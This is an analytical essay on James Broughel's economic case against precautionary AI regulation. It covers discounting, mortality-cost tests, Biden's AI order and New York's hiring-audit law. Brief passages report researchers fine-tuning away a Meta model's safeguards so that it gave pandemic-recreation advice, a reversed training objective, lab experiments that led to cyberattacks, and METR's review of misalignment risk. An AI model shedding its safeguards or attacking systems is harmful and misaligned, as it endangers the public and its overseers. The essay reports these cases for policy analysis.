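# James Broughel's case against precautionary AI regulation

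## Who is James Broughel, and what economics does he bring to AI?

James Broughel is an American economist who studies how governments write regulations and what those regulations cost. Since 2023 he has applied that work to artificial intelligence. In *Rules for Robots* (2023), he argues that an AI rule should have to pass the tests of evidence and cost that US agencies are supposed to apply to any regulation. He opposes the precautionary principle, which holds that a possible serious harm justifies restricting an activity before anyone has proved the harm. This principle puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed.

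Broughel earned his doctorate in economics at George Mason University in Virginia, in 2017 according to his Foundation for Economic Education profile. He worked at the university's Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours markets and lighter regulation, and helped develop State RegData, an index that compares how heavily US states regulate. He then became a senior fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, and a regular Forbes columnist. In 2024 he was also a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution at Stanford, where he worked on the regulation of small businesses.

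CEI's page now refers to Broughel in the past tense, and the latest work listed there dates from 2025. He has since joined the America First Policy Institute, which former Trump administration officials founded in 2021, as a senior research advisor on fiscal and regulatory analysis. Neither organisation's page gives the date of the move. His new staff profile opens with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's line that thirty linear steps lead to thirty, while thirty exponential steps lead to a billion. Nearly all of Broughel's economics also draws on compound growth.

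### How agencies are meant to justify a rule

President Clinton signed Executive Order 12866 in 1993, and it still sets the basic procedure executive agencies follow when they regulate. An agency must identify the problem it wants to solve, consider the alternatives (including doing nothing), and go ahead only if it can reasonably conclude that the benefits justify the costs. For major rules, it writes this up in a regulatory impact analysis, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews. The central part of that document is a cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's gains and losses in money to see whether the gains are larger. Some statutes forbid an agency to balance costs against benefits, and the order does not override them.

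OMB's manual for this work is Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, agencies were to discount future costs and benefits at two annual rates, 3% and 7%. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced it with a version that cut the main rate to 2% and allowed lower rates for the distant future. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one.

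This procedure requires the agency to justify a restriction, whereas the precautionary principle requires the developer to justify going ahead. Broughel wants the first arrangement for AI, but he criticizes how agencies carry it out. In *Rehabilitating the Opportunity Cost of Capital in Cost–Benefit Analysis*, Broughel (2021) complains that the method as practised has been "constructed in a way to justify what the government is already doing". His reason is that analysts leave out opportunity cost, the value of the best thing people give up when they spend resources on something else.

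### Regulation and growth

Broughel cares most about the investment that regulation prevents. Money a firm spends on compliance cannot go into equipment or research. The loss grows over time because the equipment would have earned a return, and part of that return would have bought more equipment. He compares the displaced capital to the economist Frank Knight's Crusonia plant, an imaginary crop that grows on its own and is reduced only by what people eat.

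Broughel also draws on growth theory, which he applied to policy in his book *Regulation and Economic Growth*. In that theory, a rule that uses up capital once can leave the economy poorer but growing as fast as before, while a rule that discourages research or keeps new firms out of a market can slow growth itself, so the loss increases every year.

John Dawson and John Seater estimated in 2013 that federal regulation had taken about two percentage points a year off US growth since 1949. Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto, in work for Mercatus, put the loss at 0.8 points a year since 1980. Both estimates are very large, and the first is more than double the second. Dawson and Seater measured regulation by counting pages of the federal code, while Coffey's team counted restrictive words such as "shall" and "must". Neither method distinguishes a rule that shuts out competitors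 from one that takes lead out of petrol. Much else also changed over the decades in which regulation grew, so the causal claim depends heavily on the statistical model. Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok, using a similar word count, found that regulation did not explain the decline in American business start-ups.

Broughel's survey of the field, written with Robert Hahn for the journal *Regulation & Governance*, concentrates on economic regulation, meaning controls on prices and market entry. The evidence that such controls slow productivity is fairly good, but they are very different from a safety rule for AI. Medical devices offer a closer case. Galasso and Luo found that patenting on implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability, a result that the economist Gans (2024) cites in a paper on AI adoption. Galasso and Luo's study provides better evidence of causation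 because it isolates one legal shock in one industry. But the shock came from the courts rather than regulators, and patents are only a rough measure of what patients lost.

### The mortality cost of regulation

Broughel argues that an expensive safety rule can cause more deaths than it prevents. His reasoning is a form of risk-risk analysis, which compares the risks a rule reduces with the risks it creates. Compliance costs reduce people's incomes, which leads them to spend less on their health and safety, and some of them die as a result.

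Broughel and Viscusi (2021), in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, estimate that for 2019 a rule costing more than about $108.5 million per life saved increases deaths on balance, with a range from $83.1 million to $133.8 million. At that rate, $1 billion of regulatory cost leads to about nine deaths.

The method goes back to Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*. It starts from the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small reductions in risk, scaled up to one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. People who spend sensibly keep buying health and safety until the last $10 million prevents one death. Now suppose they spend ten cents of each extra dollar of income on health. They must lose $100 million of income before their health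 spending falls by $10 million and one more person dies. So:

cutoff = value of a statistical life ÷ share of an extra dollar that people spend on health

(The round numbers here are an illustration.)

This route avoids a problem in earlier work. Studies that correlated income with death rates gave cutoffs of $8 million to $26 million, but sick people earn less, so part of the correlation reflects the effect of health on income. Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, accept that criticism and review studies of windfalls, where the money came first. The results are mixed: one study found deaths 2% lower in US counties four or more years after a Native American casino opened, but a study of Swedish lottery winners found no effect on adult mortality. Broughel and Viscusi answer that most of the null results cover only a few years, or only adults, while the damage from low income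 may build up from childhood. That is plausible, but it also means the estimated size of the effect comes mainly from theory.

The mortality test is looser than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If a life is valued at $10 million, cost-benefit analysis would reject a rule that costs $50 million per life saved and has no other benefits, but the mortality test would allow it. Nine recent air pollution rules from the Environmental Protection Agency passed the test on their average estimates, although Broughel and Viscusi doubted those estimates. The test matters more where the law forbids an agency to weigh money against lives, because it compares lives saved with lives lost. The Office of Management and Budget tried this comparison in 1992 against a workplace rule on air contaminants, and Congress called two of the office's analysts to testify.

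The cutoff in Broughel's joint work with Viscusi depends directly on the value of a statistical life, yet Broughel argued in a 2020 exchange in The Regulatory Review that this measure has fundamental flaws that make many of its uses questionable. Viscusi defended it as the mainstream method for valuing mortality risks.

### Discounting the future

Costs and benefits often arrive decades apart, so analysts compare them using a social discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down future costs and benefits. Discounting is compound interest in reverse. At 7% a year, $1 grows to $1.07, so $1.07 next year is worth $1 now. At rate r, a sum F that arrives in t years is worth F/(1 + r)^t now.

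Over long periods, the choice of discount rate matters more than nearly everything else. According to the tables in Broughel's *The Social Discount Rate* (2020), $1 million a century from now is worth $52,033 today at a 3% rate and $1,152 at 7%. Ten thousand lives saved a century from now count as 520 lives today at 3% and 12 at 7%.

Some economists take the rate from the return on private capital, since that is what the money would otherwise have earned. Others derive it from a theory of social welfare, usually through a formula that descends from the mathematician Frank Ramsey's work in the 1920s:

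r = δ + ηg

Here r is the social discount rate, δ is pure time preference (the yearly discount on people's well-being merely because it comes later), and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The parameter η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If η is 1, a person who consumes twice as much gets half the benefit from another dollar. For example, if δ is 0.5%, η is 1.5 and g is 2%, then r is 3.5%.

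Broughel objects to both terms. He grants that living people are impatient, but argues that this gives no reason to discount the lives of future generations, because "no one is impatiently waiting to be born". The ηg term gives a future dollar less weight because its owner will be richer. But analysts seldom give a rich person's dollar less weight than a poor person's within a single year, and Broughel (2018), in *The Unsettled Matter of Discounting the Future*, finds it odd to do so across time. He also doubts that anyone can add up a whole society's preferences in one function, or compare what a dollar does for Ebenezer Scrooge with what it does for a Buddhist monk.

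His alternative is a social discount rate of zero, so every dollar of consumption counts the same, whoever gets it and whenever they live. He sets δ and η to zero in the formula and describes the result as "a special case of the Ramsey social welfare function". An apparently earlier Mercatus paper of his, also titled *The Social Discount Rate*, recommended a modified weighted-average rate instead.

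A zero rate might seem to favour regulators, because it gives full weight to lives saved in the distant future. Broughel draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He wants analysts to convert each dollar of displaced investment into all the consumption it would have produced over time, using a multiplier that economists call the shadow price of capital:

shadow price = (1 − f) × R ÷ (r − f × R)

R is the return on capital and f is the share of that return that its owners reinvest. For example, if R is 7% and f is one half, a dollar of investment is worth about $2.33 of consumption when the discount rate r is 5%, and $7 when r is 4%. When r is 3.5% or lower, the sum has no limit, because the lost consumption grows at least as fast as the analyst discounts it. A saved life cannot earn interest in this way, so displaced investment outweighs it over a long enough horizon. Broughel therefore asks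 whether a project's financial return beats a hurdle rate, which he puts at about 4% and perhaps as high as 7%.

He tests the competing methods on an invented project that costs $1 billion today. In 30 years it saves 100 lives, valued at $20 million each, and yields $2 billion in cash.

| Method | Treatment of the future | Cost | Benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on capital | 5% on everything | $1 billion | $926 million | Fails |
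| Time preference | 3.5%, with each invested dollar counted as two | $1.5 billion | $1.8 billion | Passes |
| Broughel's | Zero on lives, 4% on money | $1 billion | $617 million | Fails |

The last row includes no lives, so although Broughel refuses to discount the 100 people, they make no difference to his final test. Many readers will see this as a reason to doubt the test, but Broughel accepts it as a consequence of looking far enough ahead. He argues that over an infinite horizon, the consumption that flows from capital eventually surpasses every other benefit and cost.

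Compounding still matters, and an analyst who counts only the displaced investment misses the growth it could have produced. For example, $1 billion would have grown over 50 years to about $29 billion at 7%, or about $4.4 billion at 3%, if its owners had reinvested every dollar of return.

Economists who favour low discount rates for distant generations dispute how much investment a rule displaces. In *The choice of the social discount rate and the opportunity cost of public funds*, Moore, Boardman and Vining (2013) argue that the rate should be based on time preference. By Broughel's account, they reason that taxes pay for public projects and fall mostly on consumption, because people consume more than they invest. He replies that the marginal dollar displaces more investment than the average dollar. If a quarter of the $1 billion came out of investment, the 50-year loss at 7% would be about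 $7.4 billion instead of $29 billion. Broughel concedes that there is very little consensus on the true share.

Moore and Vining (2018), in *The Social Rate of Time Preference and the Social Discount Rate*, recommend 3.5% within a generation and declining rates beyond it. One argument for declining rates relies only on uncertainty about the right rate. Suppose it is equally likely to be 3% or 7%. The average present value of $1 a century from now is then the same as if it were discounted at about 3.7%, well below the 5% midpoint, and this equivalent rate approaches 3% as the horizon lengthens. Broughel finds this argument more persuasive than those from an imagined social planner, but he argues that a lower rate also raises the cost of displaced investment, so it "need not encourage more regulation".

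### The attack on Acemoglu and Lensman

This quarrel reached AI in July 2023. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who later shared a Nobel prize, and Todd Lensman, then a graduate student there, had just released a model of how fast society should adopt a powerful new technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) describes an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. If disaster strikes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage they do is proportional to how capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

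A planner in this model moves a sector to the new technology when

gain in output now > yearly chance of disaster and lock-in × (lost old output ÷ (ρ − old growth) + net damage ÷ (ρ − new growth))

where ρ is the discount rate. Adoption should start slowly and speed up as the fear fades. The surprising result concerns growth. When the new technology improves faster, the last denominator shrinks and the possible damage swells, so after an initial period society should adopt it *more slowly*. Private firms will move too fast, because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes set sector by sector or, failing that, a ban on use in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. The published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), keeps the growth result for cases where damages are large.

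Broughel answered in a Forbes column, *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics*. He described the paper as part of a "burgeoning interest" in research that agrees with AI doomsayers, and said that its model relies on the Ramsey framework, which "stands on shaky scientific ground". Climate economists had used the same framework to price carbon emissions, and he feared that AI economists would follow their example.

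The charge does not defeat Acemoglu and Lensman's result. They assume a risk-neutral household, to whom an extra dollar is worth the same however rich it becomes. That sets η to zero, as Broughel recommends, so his complaint about giving richer generations less weight does not apply to their model. Only ρ remains in dispute, and lowering it makes the model *more* cautious.

An example with invented numbers shows how strongly the result depends on the discount rate, ρ. The new technology is twice as productive as the old one, and it improves by 3% a year while the old one improves by 1%. The yearly chance of disaster and lock-in is 1%, and damages range evenly across sectors from one to three times the technology's output. About 38% of sectors meet the planner's condition when ρ is 5%, 17% when it is 4%, and about 1% when it is 3.1%. At 3% or below, the sums become infinite and the model gives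 no answer. Broughel's zero rate causes the same problem in ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

His economics does suggest a better objection. In this model the new technology improves on schedule whether or not anyone uses it, so society loses only the output it forgoes while it waits. If early use pays for later research, as it has for AI companies, delay also slows the technology's improvement, and the loss compounds. The model also has people learn about the harms on schedule, which Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed mostly for simplicity. If people discovered the harms chiefly by using the technology, they would learn less by waiting. Gans challenges precaution on different grounds, finding in another paper that liability after the harm outperforms restrictions in advance in many scenarios.

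Broughel argues for putting investment ahead of health and safety benefits on the assumption that those benefits do not compound. In the 2021 paper, he allowed that they might compound when a policy reduces catastrophic risk, and he limited his conclusion to "ordinary, run-of-the-mill policies".

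## Why does he reject precaution for AI, and what would he put in its place?

By the autumn of 2023, senators had proposed a licensing regime for AI, and an open letter had called for a six-month pause in research. Broughel thought most such proposals skipped the step of studying the problem before writing a rule. In *Rules for Robots*, he describes rule-making that settles on a solution before anyone understands the problem as "Ready! Fire! Aim!", a phrase he borrows from William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency. He lists twelve kinds of AI risk, from privacy and bias to weapons and human extinction, and argues that agencies can already deal with many of them under existing law.

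### Restriction carries risks too

Broughel sums up the precautionary principle as the advice that it is better to be safe than sorry. Like the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, he considers it incoherent, because restricting a technology also creates risks, so an official who must avoid every risk can neither allow the technology nor restrict it. For example, banning a diagnostic AI system would spare patients its mistakes but also deny them the diagnoses it gets right.

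This argument defeats only the loosest form of the principle. The usual version requires developers to prove safety before they proceed, so an official who follows it knows to wait for the proof. Waiting may do great harm, but anyone who objects on that ground has to show how much. Broughel proposes the same kind of rule in reverse, since he wants those who advocate regulation in advance to bear the burden of proof. Both rules settle what happens when nobody has good evidence, so the choice between them depends on which rule's mistakes would do more damage.

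As evidence of the damage precaution does, Broughel cites golden rice, which scientists engineered to produce beta-carotene and so relieve vitamin A deficiency. He blames European regulation of genetically modified crops for delaying the rice, by as much as ten years on some estimates, and for the loss of "countless lives" as a result. He takes the ten-year figure from a 2019 book by the science writer Ed Regis.

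Ten years is plausible as an upper estimate, but regulation does not explain the whole wait. Researchers announced the first version of golden rice in 2000 and one with much more beta-carotene in 2005. In field trials in the following decade, the rice yielded less than the local varieties farmers preferred, so breeders had to keep working on it. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing only in 2021, and a court revoked the approval in 2024. The case shows that precaution can lead to deaths, but not how that harm compares with the risks of AI, which are of a different kind and possibly a different size.

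### The four-step test

Broughel would replace precaution with four steps drawn from Executive Order 12866 and the 2003 version of Circular A-4. He wants both Congress and agencies to follow them.

1. Demonstrate that a problem exists.
2. Define the desired outcome.
3. List alternative solutions.
4. Rank the alternatives.

Broughel's first step requires evidence of a market failure, a case in which markets leave people worse off than they could be. He wants proof that the problem is severe or systemic, not just a few striking anecdotes, and a tested theory of its cause. Suppose a facial recognition system misidentifies people of one race more often than others. Auditors could correct its mistakes one at a time, but Broughel compares this to mopping a floor under a leaky roof. If the cause is unrepresentative training data, the remedy is better data. When a problem is caused by an earlier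 regulation that keeps competitors out, he would remove that regulation.

In the second step, regulators choose a measurable goal, the data they will use to track it, and interim milestones for deciding whether to change course.

He illustrates the third step with self-driving cars. A government that wants them to be safer could do nothing, encourage the industry to set up a body that enforces its own standards, require tests before cars go on the road, or promote voluntary tests. It could also enforce maintenance schedules, set minimum performance standards, write liability laws for accidents, build a federal database of incidents, or encourage companies to build their own. An agency that compares only versions of mandatory testing has considered one of these nine options. Where a standard is necessary, Broughel prefers to specify the result, such as how accurately a car recognizes pedestrians,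 and let engineers choose the sensors.

He does not rank the nine options. For the fourth step, he offers three methods: cost-benefit analysis, cost-effectiveness analysis (which finds the cheapest way to reach a given goal), and risk-risk analysis, which he uses in his work on the mortality cost of regulation.

The test works well for cars because crashes are frequent and easy to count. It is harder to apply to a new AI model, because the developer may hold most of the evidence about its dangers. Requiring companies to test models and report incidents could produce the evidence needed for the first step, but that requirement would itself have to pass the first step. Broughel partly recognizes this difficulty. He says policymakers have very little information, calls for urgent academic research, and ranks disclosure rules as more flexible than direct controls. But he also warns that disclosure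 can burden companies with intrusive audits, and he does not put a value on the information regulators would gain.

### Prevention and resilience

Broughel adds a second framework for the existential risks that might come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of activities. Existential risks are those of human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The framework comes from a 1997 chapter on global warming by Fred Smith, the founder of CEI. Smith asked a scientific question (is the danger real?), an economic one (how bad would it be?) and a political one (can policy prevent it at a reasonable cost?). Society can then respond with prevention, which uses regulation to stop a harm in advance, or with resilience, which relies on markets and growing wealth to cope with harms when they occur.

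Broughel's answers for AGI produce eight scenarios:

| AGI is | Achieving the policy's aim is | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Not scientifically feasible | Not applicable | Resilience |
| An existential risk | Infeasible | Resilience |
| An existential risk | Feasible at high cost | Either |
| An existential risk | Feasible at low cost | Either |
| A moderate risk | Infeasible | Resilience |
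| A moderate risk | Feasible at high cost | Either |
| A moderate risk | Feasible at low cost | Either |
| Benign | Free | Resilience |

Broughel infers that resilience should be the default because it wins four scenarios and prevention wins none outright. The inference fails because counting scenarios ignores how likely and how serious each one is. In two of the four that resilience wins, there is no danger to prevent, and in the other two, prevention cannot work, so those results follow from how he defines the scenarios. The count also depends on how finely he divides them. If he had added a "medium cost" scenario for each level of risk, resilience would win four out of ten.

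The count leaves out how much prevention would save or waste in each case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the four resilience rows have a combined probability of 90%, and that prevention would waste $50 billion if one of them were true. In the remaining 10% of cases, it would save $1 trillion after its own costs. Prevention would then have an expected gain of $100 billion and an expected loss of $45 billion, so it would be the better choice even though resilience would be better in 90% of cases.

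The row for an existential risk that policy can remove at low cost is especially odd. In that case, prevention should be the better choice unless resilience would work equally well. Broughel leaves the choice open because he thinks prevention can increase existential risk, but a policy that increased the risk would not have achieved its aim.

Broughel ends his comparison with climate policy by saying that the United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, but roughly met its target anyway. In fact, the country missed the target, which was for greenhouse gas emissions to average 7% below their 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. American emissions in 2012 were still nearly 5% above the 1990 level.

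### Would a pause help malicious developers?

Broughel thinks prevention can backfire because malicious developers, unlike careful ones, do not obey the law. In *How Regulating AI Could Empower Bad Actors*, a Forbes column of June 2023, he argued that Microsoft, Google and similar companies had the expertise to develop AI safely and reputations to protect, and that if regulation held them back, the technology might pass to China or to secret projects inside the United States. An apparently later column, *Why Corporate Regulation Cannot Safeguard Against AI Existential Risks*, divides existential risks into unintended consequences and deliberate misuse. He grants that these risks deserve attention because so much is at stake, but complains that "Terminator scenarios" distract people from "the more pressing threat from bad actors".

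The argument depends on quantities he does not estimate. Suppose careful developers pose a 3% risk of catastrophe and malicious ones a 1% risk. A pause that lowers the risk from careful developers to 2% would backfire only if it raised the risk from malicious ones above 2%, more than doubling it.

A small secret group would have difficulty building a frontier AI system. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, put the cost of one at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counted only five to ten American firms that make them. A rival state could afford one, so Broughel's concern about China is stronger than his concern about secret development by Americans. He also mentions theft, but a pause would leave less to steal because fewer systems would be built.

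Open-source models are easier for malicious users to exploit, since anyone can download and alter them. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an experiment with a Meta model that had refused to help someone acquire the 1918 influenza virus. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 on further training to remove its safeguards, and it then gave step-by-step advice on recreating a deadly pandemic. Broughel wants regulation to spare open-source developers because they compete with the largest technology companies. That aim conflicts with his concern about misuse, and he does not say how he would weigh the two.

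### Pascal's mugging and the pause letter

In cost-benefit analysis, if a possible loss is large enough, as with extinction, even a tiny chance of preventing it justifies almost any expense. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a reward large enough to outweigh any doubt that he will deliver it.

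Broughel thinks advocates of AI regulation use the same reasoning to shut down debate. In these cases, he would set aside the cost-benefit calculation and ask for empirical proof that the problem exists and that the proposed solution works. If an argument meets that standard, he accepts that there may be good reason to spend heavily.

This is a sensible defence against invented dangers, but it does not help with an uncertain risk that is far from tiny. A 5% chance of catastrophe is not a Pascal's mugging, and people can have good grounds for such an estimate before they can prove anything. Broughel also wants regulators to rely on cost-benefit analysis, so it is awkward for him to suspend it where it would favour regulation. His own method of valuing investment can also produce unlimited sums.

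He applies the demand for proof to the open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risk, called for the six-month pause. Broughel thinks the letter fails the first of his four steps because its signatories assumed that models trained with more computing power are more dangerous, and in 2023 he saw little evidence for that. He also doubted their sincerity, since Elon Musk signed the letter and then launched an AI company. Musk's conduct may be evidence about his own sincerity, but it has no bearing on whether a pause would have reduced the risk.

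### When precaution makes sense

Broughel does accept precaution in some cases. He says the strictest oversight can make sense when risks are "fairly likely to occur and also devastating and irreversible". His example is AI software that would probably give people easy access to methods of making dangerous pathogens. He considers it reasonable to restrict such software by law, and says advocates of strict rules "stand on the firmest ground" here.

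Arbel and colleagues, three American law professors, would apply precaution much more widely. They recommend maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. They think it is appropriate when nobody can assign reliable probabilities and a catastrophe is plausible. Sunstein, whom Broughel cites against precaution, has defended a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for such cases.

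Arbel and colleagues answer the objection that caution would sacrifice enormous benefits by arguing that the benefits are as uncertain as the harms and that regulation need not be a ban. They add that people would keep innovating without highly capable AI, and that governments could relax the rules if they needed such AI against a pandemic or an asteroid. They also see a moral duty to err on the side of caution, because extinction is irreversible, while later generations could still choose to speed up. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also defends precaution, writing in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that it follows from decision theory.

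Maximin is a weak foundation for their case. It ignores probability, so a far-fetched catastrophe counts as much as a likely one unless someone first decides which outcomes are plausible. It also can't guide a choice when every option might end in extinction. If Broughel is right that regulation could leave the most dangerous systems to hostile states, regulating and not regulating have the same worst outcome. A later generation can speed up AI development, but that won't help people who die in the meantime for lack of a treatment.

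A more moderate form of precaution avoids these problems. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone *cost-effective* measures. It assigns no burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists and activists signed in 1998, places that burden on those who want to proceed and never mentions cost. Principles in favour of innovation also range from mild to strong. Under a mild one, governments would count the innovation that a rule would prevent, while a strong one would permit everything until someone makes a compelling case against it.

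The strong forms contradict each other, but the mild ones fit together, because both compare the costs of two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a technology is harmful, L the loss from wrongly allowing it, and C the loss from wrongly restricting it. Restriction is then worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose the harm a technology might cause is 99 times as large as the loss from restricting it, including the innovation that the restriction would prevent. Restriction is then worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. Broughel would instead require the harm to be "fairly likely" before restricting the technology, however large the harm is. If that means a chance of at least 10%, he would allow a technology with a 5% chance of causing this harm, although the expected loss from allowing it is about five times the expected loss from restricting it.

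They also disagree about what to regulate. In *Bracing for the impact of AI*, a 2023 opinion piece for The Hill, Broughel argued for separate rules for each use of AI, tailored to its risks, since "one size will not fit all". Arbel and colleagues want companies to obtain a licence before they develop a new system, with oversight of its design, training and testing. They point out that people put general-purpose models to uses their developers never intended, and that a released model is easy to copy and hard to contain. Mistakes can also happen in training. At OpenAI, a coding error once reversed the goal of a training run, and the model learned to produce the worst text it could while the researchers slept.

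### Does AI now meet his conditions?

Broughel wrote in 2023 that concrete evidence of existential risk was scarce and that AGI was "some way off". AI has advanced quickly since then, so both statements may be out of date in late 2026.

His pathogen example is the easiest to check. The experiment with the Meta model concerned written advice, and as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial of the practical part. They had 153 novices work in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is good evidence against easy access for beginners using mid-2025 models, though it does not cover trained biologists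 or later models.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, the AI company Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the one for weapons that are not novel. This is partly a precaution and does not prove that an attack is likely. But an attack would do devastating and irreversible harm, and restricting a narrow set of biological abilities sacrifices far less than restricting a whole model. Even on Broughel's terms, the case for such limits is now fairly strong.

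For loss of control, the evidence is more mixed. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, report that badly designed experiments at AI companies that summer led to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. They also cite a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. If most of those prove genuine, the problem is systemic in the sense Broughel's first step requires. The companies had not yet released the models, so rules for particular uses of AI would have come too late. The attacks also came from work at established AI companies, the kind of developer he had considered safest.

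None of these attacks was a catastrophe. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or training. But it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

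On that assessment, catastrophe from loss of control was not "fairly likely" in mid-2026, so Broughel's condition for the strictest oversight was still unmet. But if the risk was low because models had limited capability, it will grow as they improve, unless safeguards improve too. That weakens his 2023 objection to the pause letter, since computing power is one of the main sources of capability. He preferred to deal with AI risks as they emerged, and conceded that this might not work for existential risks, "although presumably there will be early signs of problems". The attacks of 2026 are plausibly such signs, and under his own method regulators would now define the outcome they want and compare ways of reaching it.

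## What does he object to in actual AI laws, and who should make them?

### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. Broughel attacked it the next day in a Forbes column, *Biden's New AI Executive Order Is Regulation Run Amok*. He thought the order prescribed solutions before anyone had assessed the problem, and warned that it "may prove one of the most dangerous government policies in years". A notice from CEI, *AI Not Science Fiction and Can Wreck Our Lives*, quotes him calling the order "the biggest policy mistake of my lifetime".

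His first objection was to the reporting requirements. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their safety test results, and who held the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Owners of large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' locations and computing power, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *The AI Executive Order*. Broughel feared that companies would run fewer safety tests if they had to share the results with the government, and that paperwork would take time away from making models safer.

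Broughel is right that the order gave companies a reason not to test. It required them to report test results but not to run tests, so a company that never looked for a danger had nothing to disclose. How much this matters depends on how much companies would test anyway. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel wrote that firms often have "potent incentives" to fix problems that threaten their finances or reputation. If so, a duty to report should not deter them much from testing. He had also welcomed voluntary agreements like the one of July 2023, in which leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test models before release and share some data. A law could remove the incentive to avoid testing by requiring tests as well, but that would mean more regulation.

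He also complained that the order offered no evidence for treating computing power and the number of parameters as measures of risk. The reporting duty applied at first to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. No publicly known general-purpose model had reached 10^26 when Biden signed the order. The Commerce Department could change both thresholds. They determined only who had to report, and a reporting duty requires less proof than a ban.

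A computing threshold also spares small firms, however well or badly it measures danger. Broughel has argued that regulation burdens small firms more than large ones, and *Rules for Robots* mentions OpenAI's call for thresholds, such as ones based on computing power, when it discusses flexible regulation. A better objection is that a fixed number goes out of date. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 1.25 × 10^25, and would not have to report it. Cheaper chips would meanwhile bring smaller companies above the threshold.

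Broughel compared the order's provisions on watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify AI-generated content, to "using a band-aid on a bone fracture". He is right that a skilled forger can remove a watermark or use a model that never adds one. But the order did not require companies to use watermarks. Under it, the Commerce Department was to study ways to label, detect and authenticate content, and the Office of Management and Budget was to write guidance for the government's own material. Authentication is harder to evade. If genuine government videos carry a cryptographic signature, a forger has to produce a valid one for the fake, and removing the signature from a real video doesn't help.

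His legal objection is the most serious. The order based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to help the government influence private production in wartime. Broughel thought the data demands might be illegal, and he said President Trump had already stretched the law to buy ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. A Mercatus Center brief makes a similar case in more detail, arguing that earlier presidents used the law for tangible supply-chain and production crises. In the order's defence, the law lets the president collect information needed to administer it, and the Commerce Department had long used that power to survey defence industries. But those surveys measured industrial capacity, and requiring regular reports on the safety of a commercial product comes much closer to regulating it.

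No court ruled on the question. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, so the direct cost would have been small compared with what those companies spend on training. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The order was in force for less than 15 months, which is too short to show that it was the mistake of a lifetime or that it made anyone safer.

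### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. An independent auditor must test the software every year for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software.

The auditor compares how often the software selects people from each group:

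impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

For example, if a tool puts forward 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, unless another anti-discrimination law prohibits it.

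Broughel warned in 2023 that the costs of this law "could well end up being substantial" and that it might influence practices outside New York, but he did not estimate the costs. Most of the later evidence suggests that the law did very little. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 (about 5%) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3%) had posted the notice to candidates. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, and the law leaves employers considerable room to decide that their software is not covered.

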